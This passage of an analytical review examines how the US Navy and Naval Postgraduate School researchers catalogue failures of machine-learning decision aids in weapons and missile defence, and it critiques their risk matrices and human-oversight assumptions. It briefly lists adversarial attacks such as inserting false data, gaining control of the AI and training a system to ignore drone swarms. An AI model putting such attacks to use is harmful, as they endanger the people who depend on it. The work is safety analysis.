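| Operator-induced error (3) | AI loses "trust" in the operator; operator misuses the system; operator fails in his or her part of the decision |
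| Adversarial attack (4) | Hacking; deception; inserting false data; gaining control of the AI |

An underfitted model performs poorly even on its training data, while an overfitted model performs very well on that data but badly on new cases. The cost function measures the error that training tries to reduce, so a model trained with the wrong one may become very good at a task other than the intended one.

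Several entries, including overreliance and an enemy's control of the system, appear in both the table of failure modes and the table of root causes. An analyst could therefore record overreliance as the cause of overreliance, which would not identify anything to fix. For the Patriot crews, a more useful root cause would be training that taught them to trust the system and react quickly.

*Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021) lists three human-machine issues related to an AI losing trust in its operator: the system identifies an operator's error, misuse, or inattention or fatigue. Detecting a tired operator seems like a safeguard, but it would be a failure if the software were wrong, for example if it locked out an alert officer who had good reason to reject its advice.

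### Who compiled the list

Nagy and Miller credit the table of failure modes to a 2017 conference paper by José Faria on failure modes in machine learning, and credit only the root causes to Bonnie Johnson, a systems engineer at the Naval Postgraduate School. But students at the school who applied the list to missile defence credit the failure modes to Johnson as well.

The list more likely originated with Johnson's team. A project poster the team produced with Miller has all twelve modes in the same words and does not credit Faria. Nagy sponsored the project, so both he and Miller could have drawn on its material. Nagy and Miller's paper also cites a talk Johnson gave on 3 March 2021. Johnson and Nagy spoke at the same webinar that day, and her subject included failure modes, according to the Acquisition Research Program's *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Defense Programs* (2021).

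Faria probably supplied ideas about machine learning, not the table. Johnson includes Faria's 2017 paper in a general list of references. *Machine Learning Safety* (Faria, 2018) surveys how learned systems differ from explicitly programmed ones, which would be most relevant to the category of faulty recommendations. If the 2017 paper contains the same table, the attribution to Johnson's team is wrong.

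Neither the poster nor the symposium paper reports how often the failures occur or describes any test of whether different analysts classify them the same way. The list seems to rest on literature and engineering judgement. It also changed quickly. Johnson's 2022 version drops misunderstanding and operator error from the failure modes and adds a poor decision by an AI in automated mode. Analysts also can't treat any version as complete, since Johnson (2021) warns in *Artificial Intelligence Systems* that AI may fail suddenly, in unanticipated ways and for reasons that are difficult to find.

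### The safety review and its 465 combinations

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA) certifies that Navy weapons are safe. Its evaluators try to identify the possible outcomes of each weapon function, their likelihood and their consequences. Nagy and Miller wanted the evaluators to consider the AI failure modes and root causes for every function that uses machine learning.

In one of the school's examples, a weapon navigates by recognising a turn point with radar. Someone has labelled the point's elevation as 1,500 feet when it should be 1,500 metres, or about 4,900 feet. The root cause is mislabelled data, the function is navigation, and the weapon may fly into the ground.

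The Naval Postgraduate School multiplies 31 root causes by "at least 15" functions to get at least 465 possible failure combinations. Its table lists only 13 functions, from transport and storage through launch and navigation to target identification, arming and effects, which would give 403 combinations.

The number is useful mainly because it gives the size of a checklist. Evaluators who must give a reason for leaving a cell blank are less likely to overlook terrain avoidance while studying target identification closely. The number also helps them plan the work, since 465 cells at ten minutes each would take about 78 hours.

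Many of the cells will be empty. Mislabelled training data can't cause a failure in a storage bunker that has no learning software, and overreliance hardly applies to a fuze that arms on a timer with nobody watching. Nagy and Miller suggest that machine learning could support navigation, avoidance and target recognition. A weapon that used machine learning only for those three functions would have 93 cells to examine.

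The remaining cells are not independent. A corrupted data set could affect both navigation and target recognition, and a data set may be incomplete because it lacks rare examples. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* warns that a model's errors are not usually random and may be associated with particular kinds of input.

Any probability estimated from the grid depends on whether the combinations occur independently. Suppose each of the 93 combinations has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring on a mission. If they are independent, about 9% of missions will have at least one. If they all come from the same fault and always occur together, the figure is 0.1%. An assessor can't tell from the count alone which figure is closer to the truth.

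The grid also omits failures that occur only when several causes combine, such as the loss of the British Tornado in 2003. The 31 root causes form 465 pairs, and the grid has no cell for any of them.

Likelihoods can also change during a weapon's service. In *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology*, a related study that Nagy also sponsored, Berzins (2021) points out that standard risk analysis assumes that each unwanted event has a constant probability. An enemy is much more likely to jam a system in war than in peacetime, so evaluators might need at least two ratings for the same cell.

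A catalogue can still be useful despite these limits. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, a commentary on research into automation, argues that a taxonomy could help testers identify hazards in operational systems, though it may not directly explain how to prevent failures. NOSSA's evaluators would use the Navy list for much the same purpose.

### Interdependence analysis

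To decide which cells to focus on, evaluators need to know where people and software depend on each other. Nagy and Miller use interdependence analysis, a table-based method from an engineering approach called coactive design. Matthew Johnson (not the Johnson behind the failure list) and colleagues described coactive design in 2014.

In the example, a truck carries two package-delivery robots to a drop-off point, and the robots continue by another route to one or two recipients. A user approves the choice of robots and route, then supervises the delivery through a graphical interface.

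The analyst first breaks the work into tasks, then subtasks, then the capacities each subtask requires. Delivering a package includes identifying the customer, which requires the capacity to recognise a person. The published table numbers 15 capacities, of which three use machine learning:

- A naive Bayes algorithm, a simple statistical method, selects the most useful data about each leg of the route.
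- A random forest, which combines many decision trees, estimates probabilities and fills in missing data.
- Computer vision identifies the customer.

Other algorithms search for pairings of robot and route, but Nagy and Miller say these need no special attention because they do not learn from data. The algorithms can still give a bad answer, which the Navy's existing software checks would have to catch.

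Next, the analyst rates each performer's capacity by colour. Green means the performer can do the task, yellow means it is not perfectly reliable, orange means it has some capacity but not enough, and red means it has none. A separate colour scheme covers the support other team members can give. An analyst might rate the robot's vision yellow for recognising a customer in daylight and orange at night. The ratings are subjective, as the paper notes, but assigning them makes the analyst consider each exchange between the user and the software.

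The colours then show how many paths lead to success. If the user can recognise the customer from the camera picture, the delivery can continue when the robot's vision fails. If neither the user nor the robot can recognise the customer alone, that task is a single point of failure that needs design work or might prevent certification. Analysts normally compare a machine doing a task with human support against a human doing it with machine support, but in this example the robot always travels and delivers.

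The last step is to ask whether the partners are observable, predictable and directable. The user can observe the robot's position and current state on the interface, predict its next moves from a route window, and direct it by approving a route, taking manual control or aborting. The user can also change the required likelihood of success or replace a learned method with a traditional one. The same questions apply to the robot's view of the user. For example, a robot that waits for approval should be able to detect whether the user has answered.

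Nagy and Miller add the failure list at this stage. For each machine-learning row, evaluators ask whether the software could give a faulty recommendation, whether its operators could misuse or misunderstand it, and whether an enemy could attack it. Nagy and Miller recommend another column for the root causes evaluators suspect and their reasons.

The method also exposes a weakness in the example, which relies on the interface for human supervision in all 15 rows. If an enemy jams the link behind the interface, the user may lose the map, the route window and the abort button together, so they would not count as separate safeguards against jamming. The truck driver or recipient might still be able to help on the spot.

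### Does human involvement make a function less critical?

Nagy and Miller use interdependence analysis to solve a certification problem. By their account, MIL-STD-882E requires a thorough code check for critical software functions. They consider this impractical for machine learning, because the complex mathematics makes it hard to work out how an algorithm reaches its answer. However, a function's criticality rating depends partly on its autonomy, meaning how far it operates without human intervention. If designers add a person who can monitor or override the function, it becomes less autonomous, its rating falls and it no longer needs the code check.

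They try this on the naive Bayes algorithm and conclude that an evaluator could rate its criticality as relatively low, because the evaluator or user can inspect its statistics, run it again or insert data directly, and might notice signs of enemy tampering.

The paper gives credit for human involvement, but adding a person also adds ways to fail. Five of the twelve failure modes, and at least seven of the 31 root causes, concern the operator. The paper acknowledges part of this problem, noting that a user who can change the data can introduce errors. It proposes proper training as the remedy, but the standard ranks training near the bottom of its list of remedies. The paper also names overreliance as a root cause that might need deeper examination, but does not reduce the credit for human involvement to account for it.

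Their argument depends on whether a person can intervene, which is different from how often the person catches mistakes. They worry about an algorithm that is 90% accurate at telling a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower. A rating based only on the presence of a human check would be the same whether the person caught nine in ten of the algorithm's errors or three in ten.

There is evidence that human backup can fail when it is needed most. Berzins found that a major cause of accidents with automatic controls, such as aircraft and car autopilots, was that people lacked situation awareness when the system handed control back to them. People who supervise automation also get less practice at doing the work by hand. The team had not expected this finding, but its students then found Navy examples.

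Another problem with the package-delivery table is that it names the evaluator as the supporting human for both the naive Bayes algorithm and the random forest. An evaluator who examines the statistics before certification can't correct an error during a mission. The text says that the user could also intervene, and the user must approve the final route, but any reduction in autonomy should depend on whoever will be present during the mission.

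The best reply to the objection is that the Navy would lose little by giving up the code check. Reading code can reveal a programming mistake, but it is unlikely to show that a model has learned to confuse steeples with launchers. A user who can see the target might notice that error. Nagy and Miller also call final approval authority "meaningless" if the user lacks the knowledge to have confidence in the algorithm's answer. For the random forest, they want the interface to show where data is missing, how the algorithm estimated the missing data and how reliable the estimate is. They concede that a human check on computer vision may not be feasible in some other systems, where the Navy might have to accept the risk.

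This reply supports replacing one kind of review with another, but not reviewing the function less. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) includes code analysis among the basic tools for safety-critical systems, alongside hazard analysis, redundancy and rigorous testing. If NOSSA drops the code check because a person will catch the software's mistakes, it needs evidence that the person does catch them. Evaluators could plant wrong identifications in a realistic exercise. If users caught all 29 of 29, evaluators could be 95% confident that users catch at least 90% of such errors, provided that the trials were independent and resembled real missions. Evaluators would also need to count the correct identifications that users rejected.

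Human intervention is one of several remedies. Johnson and colleagues place it under "safe fail", measures that keep a system safe after something goes wrong. They also recommend making models easier for designers to interpret, validating training data, and continuing audits and training during operations. They propose metacognition as well, in which the AI monitors itself for signs of failure. Berzins recommends early warnings when an autopilot meets unusual conditions, so that the supervisor can pay attention before a handover. These measures could make human supervision more effective, since a person who knows when the software is likely to be wrong has a better chance of catching the error.

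Nagy and Miller do not claim that interdependence analysis completely solves the problem of evaluating machine learning. They suggest that NOSSA might require developers to submit an analysis with each certification request, and might need to follow up with operational users during a system's first years. They also advise against updating training data on deployed platforms. In their example, a ship with a poor connection receives a damaged file that its crew believes is complete, so nobody can say how likely the weapon is to malfunction. Even an intact update could make earlier user trials outdated. They want NOSSA to re-examine every update, but predict that it will be unable to keep up as machine learning spreads.

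## Three missile-defence scenarios turned into a risk assessment

In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) tried to work out two things that a list of failure modes doesn't show: how a failure would unfold in a particular air and missile defence mission, and which failures deserve attention first. They were five master's students at the Naval Postgraduate School, supervised by Bonnie Johnson and Scot Miller, who had worked on the school's list of failure modes. Their study appears to be the fullest public example of deriving AI failure modes from scenarios.

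They analysed a hypothetical "battle management aid", software that uses machine learning to track incoming missiles and aircraft and recommend a response. They mostly assumed that the aid would advise a crew, not fire on its own.

### A generic engagement

The team began with a four-step model of an ordinary engagement. For each step, it listed safety concerns, meaning things that could go wrong.

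| Step | What happens | Concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Sensors detect, track and identify an object | 9 | Mistaking a friendly aircraft for a threat |
| Communicate | The aid and the crew share information and choose a course of action | 7 | Mistrust of the AI's recommendation |
| Engage | The system selects a launcher, commands it and fires | 7 | Launching the wrong interceptor |
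| Kill assessment | The system checks whether it destroyed the target and whether to fire again | 7 | Recording a miss as a kill |

The team classified each of the 30 concerns under one or more of four failure types: operational (a system malfunctions or fails to work with another), AI programming, adversarial attack and human-machine interaction. Twelve concerns fall under human-machine interaction.

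Some of the labels are odd. Under "engage", the list attributes an operator's failure to follow the recommended command only to adversarial attack, with a note about a possible insider threat. That part of the list has no entry for a loyal operator who holds fire because the track looks like a friendly jet.

The team also listed ten hazards common to computer systems, such as power loss and corrupt data, and then picked out four key AI problems. One of these, a wrong or ineffective recommendation, could arise in any engagement, so the team considered it throughout. It wrote a scenario for each of the other three.

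- **Ballistic missile defence.** An intercontinental missile, probably nuclear, is heading for the United States. Commanders work out a response from their standard procedures while the aid works out its own, and the crew must choose between them.
- **Ship self-defence.** A destroyer's aid has observed many drone swarms, all harmless. A smaller, hostile swarm approaches, the aid does not classify it as a threat, and the drones attack the ship. The team points out that an enemy could send harmless swarms on purpose, to train the software to ignore them.
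- **Area defence.** Bombers launch cruise missiles at an airfield from beyond the range of its sensors. A strategic-level aid recommends dealing with the bombers, but the aid responsible for the local battle gives priority to the missiles.

### Hazard trees

The analysts drew a hazard tree for each scenario. The tree starts from a mishap and works backwards, first to the hazards that could lead to it and then to the failure modes that could produce each hazard. In the ballistic-missile scenario, the mishap is the warhead reaching its target. The analysts found four hazards and gave each one a branch for the crew and a branch for the AI.

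| Hazard | Crew failure modes | AI failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Response is too slow | Failure to make a time-sensitive decision; failure of timely protocols with the aid | Failure to recommend in time; failure to update a time-sensitive recommendation |
| Countermeasure is ineffective | Conflicting recommendations | Failure of countermeasure calculation; failure of misfire protocol or calculation |
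| Crew or aid selects the wrong object as the lethal one | Outdated procedures; limited training | Failure of impact calculation; failure to detect a subsystem error |
| Countermeasure arrives at the wrong place or time | Delayed decision after conflicting recommendations; incorrect procedures or training | Failure of impact calculation; failure to update a time-sensitive recommendation |

The tree has 15 entries but only 13 different failure modes, because two of the AI's modes each appear under two hazards. Some entries are really root causes. Limited training, for example, could cause a delayed decision.

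A hazard tree can also show whether failures matter alone or only in combination. Suppose the crew and the aid are each late in 10% of engagements, independently. The missile then gets through in 19% of engagements if either delay is enough, but in only 1% if both must be late. The team rated each failure mode separately, so its ratings don't distinguish between these cases.

Across the three scenarios, the team found 29 failure modes: 13 for ballistic missile defence, nine for the ship and seven for the airfield. A mode could have several failure types. Nineteen modes were operational, 15 involved AI programming, eight involved human-machine interaction and two involved an adversary's attack. All 29 related to the "communicate" step, so the team concluded that communication was imperative. This result partly reflects how the team divided the engagement, since "communicate" includes nearly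 all the decision-making by both crew and aid.

### The distrust scenario, from launch to mitigation

In the ballistic-missile scenario, radars detect the missile and a command network passes the track to the commanders and the AI aid. The commanders choose a response based on their concept of operations (CONOPS), the document describing how they expect to fight, but the aid recommends a different response. The team called this safety concern mistrust of the AI's recommendation, and it leads to three closely related entries in the risk assessment.

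| Failure mode | Likelihood | Impact | Risk | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to make a time-sensitive decision | High | Critical | High | User training and standards; up-to-date CONOPS; a required reaction time |
| Conflicting recommendations | Medium high | Critical | High | Annual CONOPS updates; programming the aid to follow the CONOPS |
| Delayed decision after conflicting recommendations | Medium high | Serious | High | Response-time standards; user training |

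The team considered failure to make a time-sensitive decision the scenario's highest risk. It rated the likelihood high because the commanders' answer already differed from the aid's, and the impact critical because lives and assets would be at stake. Developers would set the reaction time, training standards and CONOPS while refining the concept. After fielding, units would train their crews and update the CONOPS at least once a year.

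Programming the aid to follow the CONOPS would prevent some pointless disagreements. But an aid that always recommends what the CONOPS prescribes offers the crew little besides speed. If the CONOPS is wrong for the situation, the crew and the aid will make the same mistake.

The team rated the impact of conflicting recommendations as critical because a user who does not trust the AI may make the wrong decision. This assumes that the AI is right. The study opens with a short story based on the same assumption. A young naval officer sees a warning that a missile is approaching an aircraft carrier, doubts it and telephones his captain. While he hesitates, the AI destroys the missile with a laser. If the object had been a Navy jet, he would have been right to hesitate.

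Overreliance is not among the 29 failure modes, although the team's starting list includes operators who trust the system too much. The study's conclusions also mention overconfidence in the combat system of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner in 1988, and overreliance contributed to the Patriot shootdowns. The team evidently knew about the problem but left it out by choosing a scenario about distrust.

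None of the nine failure modes in the ship scenario involves human-machine interaction, so the catalogue treats the attack almost entirely as a problem of data and software. The scenario could have included such a failure. The crew might see the swarm on a camera and do nothing because the aid has given no warning. Students with an automated aid made much the same mistake in Skitka and colleagues' flight task.

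### How many modes came out low, moderate and high

The team rated likelihood and impact on five-level scales and combined them in a matrix to get the risk level. Its summary tables list nine low risks, 18 moderate and 15 high, but two entries contradict the detailed ratings. The AI's failure to recommend in time was rated low but is listed as both low and high, and the misfire failure was rated high but is listed as moderate. The counts below follow the detailed ratings.

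| Source of risk | Low | Moderate | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common computer hazards | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Ballistic missile defence | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Ship self-defence | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Area defence | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| All | 9 | 17 | 15 | 41 |

The team then assigned mitigations to five phases of acquisition. Most entries have mitigations in several phases.

| Phase | Entries with a mitigation | Typical mitigations |
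|---|---|---|
| Concept refinement | 15 | Response-time standards, training standards, CONOPS |
| Technology development | 19 | Suitable algorithms, software that takes the user's input into account |
| System development and demonstration | 17 | Fault tolerance, software that follows the CONOPS |
| Production | 22 | Completed programming, network protections |
| Operations and support | 35 | Refresher training, CONOPS updates, new threat data, audits, backups |

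The team concluded that most risks can be mitigated before deployment. Its tables list at least one mitigation in the first four phases for 36 of the 41 entries, but they also list work after fielding for 35. One of the six entries without such work is the local commanders' mistrust of the strategic aid in the airfield scenario. The proposed remedy is software that can process and prioritise several recommendations, with no training or drills for the commanders.

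Many of the mitigations are too vague to check. An appendix lists "programming" as the remedy for 18 entries, including that mistrust. A developer would have to work out what the program should do before writing a requirement. The phases also come from an older model of Pentagon acquisition. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows that current programmes use an Adaptive Acquisition Framework, whose instruction changed as recently as April 2026. A manager would have to adapt the schedule to that framework.

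### What the likelihoods measure

The team had no failure data. It acknowledged that the risks of a hypothetical system could not be quantified, and relied on its members' experience in risk analysis and military tactics.

A more serious problem is that the likelihood ratings rest on different assumptions. The team rated an inflexible strategic aid as highly likely to fail because, in the scenario, nobody had programmed it to handle disagreement. The team rated a leak of training data to the enemy as unlikely because many protective measures would be in place. Comparing a rating that assumes a defect with one that assumes safeguards reveals little about which problem is more common.

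Even a well-judged likelihood within a scenario must be multiplied by how often the scenario arises to give the likelihood of the failure in service. Suppose the aid and the commanders disagree in one engagement in 50, and the crew then decides too late 60% of the time. The failure is very likely once they disagree, but it affects only 1.2% of engagements.

The ratings also change within the study. In the risk analysis, conflicting recommendations have a medium-high likelihood and a critical impact. In the conclusions, conflicting guidance has a medium likelihood and a minor impact, and a few pages later the trust deficit has a medium-low probability and severe consequences. The probability of conflict between the strategic and local aids goes from low to medium-high within the same chapter. The team may have been rating slightly different events each time, but doesn't say so.

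How the team combined the ratings is also unclear. The team reports averaging them for each scenario and getting moderate for ballistic missile defence and high for the other two. If low counts as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, the averages are 2.1 for ballistic missile defence, 2.2 for the ship and 2.6 for the airfield, so the ship scenario should also be moderate. An average is also a poor summary of risk, because adding ten low-risk entries to the ship scenario would cut its average to about 1.6 without making the ship any safer.

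### A framework for information security

The team based its ratings on the Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote to manage the security and privacy of information systems. The framework's impact levels concern the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the crew ignores an aid's correct and timely recommendation, none of these is lost, but the missile may still get through.

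The framework probably influenced the mitigations as well. The study is specific about firewalls, access controls and staff vetting, but much less specific about how a crew should handle a disagreement with the aid. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (Department of War, 2025), which MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* describes as the old framework's replacement. The new construct is also about cyber defence, so it would be no better suited to teaming failures.

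MIL-STD-882E, the military safety standard, would have been a more natural choice. AcqNotes' summary, *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, confirms that the standard's process must cover hazards from AI and autonomy. The team cited the standard when tracing failure modes but did not use its risk matrix. Using the matrix would have changed the results, because a hazard that could kill someone can't be a low risk under the standard unless designers have eliminated it, and all four low-rated entries in the ballistic-missile scenario lie on branches that end with a nuclear warhead reaching its target.

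The standard would have helped the team less with remedies. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) observes that the standard gives little detail on specific mitigations for each level of risk.

### The trouble with ranking ordinal scores

Levels such as "medium" and "high" are ordinal, which means they have an order but the distances between them are undefined. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

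The ratings in the missile-defence study allow such a reversal. In the ballistic-missile scenario, one entry for a failed impact calculation has a medium-low likelihood and a critical impact, which makes it a moderate risk. In the ship scenario, the failure to respond in time has a medium-high likelihood and a serious impact, which makes it a high risk. Suppose the first failure has a 30% chance of happening and would kill 100,000 people, while the second has a 70% chance and would kill 50. The expected deaths are 30,000 and 35, but the matrix ranks the second failure as the higher risk.

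The impact levels do little to separate the entries. The team rated 25 of the 31 scenario entries serious or critical, and often justified both levels by saying that life and assets were at stake. The order therefore depends mostly on likelihood, which the team knew least about. Clearer definitions might help, but Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites research in which people interpreted verbal descriptions very differently even after receiving guidance on what they meant.

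Multiplying the levels creates further problems. The study's conclusions give its three main risks as 2 × 4, 3 × 4 and 4 × 4. These are positions on a matrix, but a reader could easily multiply them and decide that the last risk is twice as large as the first. The result of the multiplication can also depend on which end of the scale is called 1, according to a Society of Petroleum Engineers summary of a review of 30 papers that used risk matrices.

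The ranking of two teaming failures from the airfield scenario depends on whether 5 or 1 is the worst level. Mistrust of the strategic aid has a medium-low likelihood and a critical impact. The local commanders' failure to report their response to the strategic aid has a medium likelihood and a serious impact. If 5 is the worst level, mistrust scores 2 × 5 = 10 and the failure to report scores 3 × 4 = 12, so the failure to report ranks as worse. If 1 is the worst level, mistrust scores 4 × 1 = 4 and the failure to report scores 3 × 2 = 6, so mistrust ranks as worse because a lower score now means a worse failure.

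*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 such problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. For an aid that nobody has built, an analyst would have to put numbers on guesses. This would make the guesses explicit, and the analyst could give ranges, but it would not supply the missing evidence.

### Why an ordering may be enough

The best defence of the study is that its readers didn't need probabilities yet. A developer with only a concept has to decide which problems to design against and which to test first. A rough ranking of concerns can guide those decisions, and a mistake in the ranking may only waste some effort. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, argues that the discussion a matrix provokes is sometimes more useful than the rating. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) adds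 that most theoretical criticism concerns quantitative matrices, and that there is little research on the merits of qualitative ones.

This defence works only if reasonable disagreement about the ratings wouldn't change the order of the risks much. A simple check is to lower the likelihood of every high-risk entry by one level and read the matrix again. In the missile-defence study, ten of the 15 would stay high, including conflicting recommendations and the failure to make a time-sensitive decision. The other five would become moderate, including the delayed decision after conflicting recommendations. A developer could reasonably start with the ten, although the check can't reveal failures that the team left out, such as overreliance.

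The ranking can't support a decision to field the system because it includes no estimate of how often a crew and its aid would fail. Cruz and colleagues recommended quantitative risk analysis once such aids existed, and separate reliability studies by the services and the Pentagon. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the think tank IAPS, also calls for acquisition standards on the reliability of military decision aids.

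### Choosing scenarios

The team chose one scenario for its impact (a nuclear missile), one for its likelihood (a large warship is an attractive target) and one because warfare is expected to shift towards small forward bases. It drew the details largely from its members' own experience. Two worked for the Missile Defense Agency, two worked for Army engineering organisations, and the fifth was a Marine helicopter pilot. The team consulted the director of machine learning at Chess.com about training data, but describes no interviews with missile crews.

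The team's experience probably made the scenarios more realistic, but it is a poor guide to conditions its members hadn't met. The ballistic-missile scenario has an extreme threat but fairly easy working conditions. There is one missile, the sensors and command network work, and the description doesn't mention fatigue or missing staff. The Tornado's loss in 2003 involved a less powerful weapon, but the missile-defence crew faced a much harder situation, with a mislabelled aircraft, little time and poor communications.

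An analyst who picks the most typical missions will almost never include rare conditions, so these have to be chosen deliberately. One approach is to list the conditions that could change how the crew and the aid work together, then vary them systematically. Six conditions with two settings each give 64 combinations, which is too many to work through by hand, but six scenarios are enough to include every pairing of settings from any two conditions at least once. In the table below, a cross marks the harder setting.

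| Scenario | AI is wrong | Seconds to decide | Many tracks | No independent information | Tired crew | Fires unless stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | | | | | |
| B | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| C | × | × | × | | | |
| D | × | | | × | × | |
| E | | × | | × | | × |
| F | | | × | | × | × |

Scenario A is a useful baseline, because a failure mode that appears even there doesn't depend on stress. Scenario D is a good place to look for overreliance. Scenario E covers a crew that wrongly stops a correct engagement. The grid includes every pair of conditions but not every larger combination. The Tornado's combination of a wrong label, little time and no independent information occurs only in B, where everything else is also going wrong. An analyst should add such combinations when an accident or an exercise suggests them. Crews can also suggest conditions that engineers would leave off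 the list.

### When to stop

An analyst can stop adding scenarios when new ones no longer reveal anything new and important. The missile-defence team was far from that point. Its table comparing the three scenarios assigns each of the 29 modes to only one scenario, so every mode in the last scenario was new.

Under the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule of thumb, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the share of observations so far that are the only one of their kind. In the study's table, that share is 29 out of 29, or 100%.

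Some failure modes look new only because they are worded differently. "Failure to provide timely recommendation" in the ballistic-missile scenario is much the same as "failure to provide timely engagement response" in the ship scenario. Two modes describing late updates also match each other, as do three describing ineffective recommendations. Merging these leaves 25 modes, 22 of which occur in only one scenario, and lowers the estimate to 22 out of 29, or 76%. The true figure may be lower still, because the formula assumes a random sample of scenarios and the team chose its three to be different, but it would have to be much lower to justify stopping at three.

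The estimate also treats all new failure modes as equally important. An analyst might instead stop once the scenarios cover every pair of conditions and several more in a row have added no mode that could kill someone or lose the mission, or that needs a new remedy. Someone outside the team should ideally write the last few scenarios, since the team may have stopped finding new failures only because it ran out of ideas.

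## Tracing failures through paired human and machine decision loops

A scenario tree starts from a mishap, so analysts can miss a failure if they never imagine the mishap it leads to. They can instead start from the normal task and examine every point where the person and the machine pass something to each other. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, of the British firm Synoptix, set out a method for doing this in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (December 2025).

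"Left shifting" means doing an analysis earlier in development, while the design is still cheap to change. Miller argued for this in *Human Representation Taxonomy for Model-Based Systems Engineering* because engineers increasingly use computer models to settle designs early. If those models leave people out, the engineers may make decisions without any insight into how people will affect the system.

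### Two loops at different speeds

The method uses the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots (Schneier on Security, *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, 2025). For a human operator, *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) defines observing as sensing the environment, orienting as understanding what was sensed and predicting from it, deciding as forming a course of action, and acting as carrying it out.

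A machine can go through the same stages. Larwood and colleagues' example is an invented AI aid that recommends changes to an airport's landing schedule. The two loops might run like this:

| Stage | Air traffic controller | AI aid |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Watches the radar and hears a pilot's request | Receives flight and weather data |
| Orient | Works out which aircraft are most urgent | Estimates arrival times and delays |
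| Decide | Chooses a landing order | Selects a landing order to recommend |
| Act | Instructs the pilots | Updates the schedule once the controller approves |

Blaha (2018), in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Decision Making*, had already described a human-machine team as two loops running at once, with noisy channels between them and no shared memory, so the controller and the aid can have different pictures of the traffic.

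*Employing MBSE to Assess and Evaluate Human Teaming in Military Aviation Command and Control* (LaMonica, Drnec and Miller, 2022) applied paired loops to military aviation. MBSE, or model-based systems engineering, describes a system through linked models instead of separate documents. Larwood and colleagues call the paper's "OODA²" diagrams a strong foundation, but say that it had no taxonomy for sorting the failures it demonstrated and was not part of a defined process for working out their impact. The Synoptix method tries to provide both. American modelling work has continued with *Applying a Systems Modeling Language Extension to Human–AI Team Design* (Miller and Todd, 2026), which describes a notation for designing teams of people and AI agents.

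A person may need seconds or minutes to complete a decision loop that an AI agent could complete much faster (Couch and Miller, 2025, *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*). Suppose the landing aid updates its recommendation every two seconds, and the controller needs 20 seconds to work through one. If each update has an independent 5% chance of changing the landing order, the order will change at least once during about 40% of the controller's readings. A developer who compared each update only with the one before would find the order unchanged in 95% of comparisons.

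Couch and Miller conclude that AI can't speed up a decision while a person is "in the loop" for it, meaning that they take part in every stage. They suggest keeping people in the loop for higher-level decisions and "on the loop" for lower-level ones, where they watch and can intervene. In their example, a pilot decides whether an aircraft is hostile, while the AI combines the sensor readings and recommends an identification. The display shows when the sensors disagree, so the pilot can choose which to rely on or look for more information.

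### The five steps

1. **Draw the activity.** The analyst gives the person and the machine a "swimlane" each, which holds that participant's actions, and connects the actions with arrows.
2. **Find the interactions.** An interaction is an arrow from one participant's action to another's. In a paired-loop diagram, it ends at the receiver's "observe" stage.
3. **Apply generic failure modes.** These could apply to almost any system. One example is "autonomy output is unstable".
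4. **Specialise them to the application.** For the landing aid, the same entry becomes "the recommended sequence is changing frequently".
5. **Trace causes and effects.** The analyst follows the arrows upstream to what could have produced the failure, and downstream to what it could lead to.

Generic failure modes save work because analysts can reuse them across projects, but they are hard to test. Two analysts might disagree about whether an output is "unstable", but they could more easily agree on how many times a landing order changed in a minute.

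Larwood and colleagues concentrate on steps two to four. They offer no fixed procedure for tracing a failure, because the procedure depends on the system, but they explain how to look for designs that amplify or dampen a failure as it moves through the system. Their example is a light that turns green when a reading is above 50% and red otherwise, so it flickers when the reading hovers around 50%. The remedy is hysteresis, which makes a switch harder to reverse. The light might turn green at 55% and stay green until the reading falls below 45%.

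The landing aid could likewise keep its current order unless a new one saved at least two minutes. This would give the controller time to read the recommendation, but it could also hold back an urgent change, so emergencies would need to bypass the rule.

Step two finds only the interactions that are in the diagram. If the controller changes the landing order by radio and nobody tells the aid, the aid will go on planning with the old order, but the diagram will have no arrow to examine. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a similar problem because their communications equipment had not arrived. A diagram of Patriot as designed would have shown a link that the crew didn't have. An analyst should therefore also ask what information each participant needs at each stage and whether an arrow supplies it.

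### Questions about the user's intent

For each interaction, the analyst works through sets of questions that Larwood and colleagues call "lenses". The main question in the human intent lens is whether the user intends to use the AI's output as the designer intended. The possible answers are Parasuraman and Riley's four terms: use, misuse, abuse and disuse.

Larwood and colleagues give no example of abuse, the one term that concerns designers and managers. Asking about the user's intent would not reveal it, so the analyst would also have to ask about the managers' intentions.

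The lens is also meant to identify use outside the system's intended scope, which could plausibly happen in the landing example. The invented aid is supposed to stop delays from spreading to other flights. If a controller consults it about an aircraft short of fuel, the landing order that causes the least delay might leave that aircraft waiting. Larwood and colleagues do not trace this failure, though it seems at least as serious as the one they chose.

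### Questions about the machine's behaviour

The machine behaviour lens has six questions. The examples in the last column apply them to the landing aid.

| Property | Question | Possible failure |
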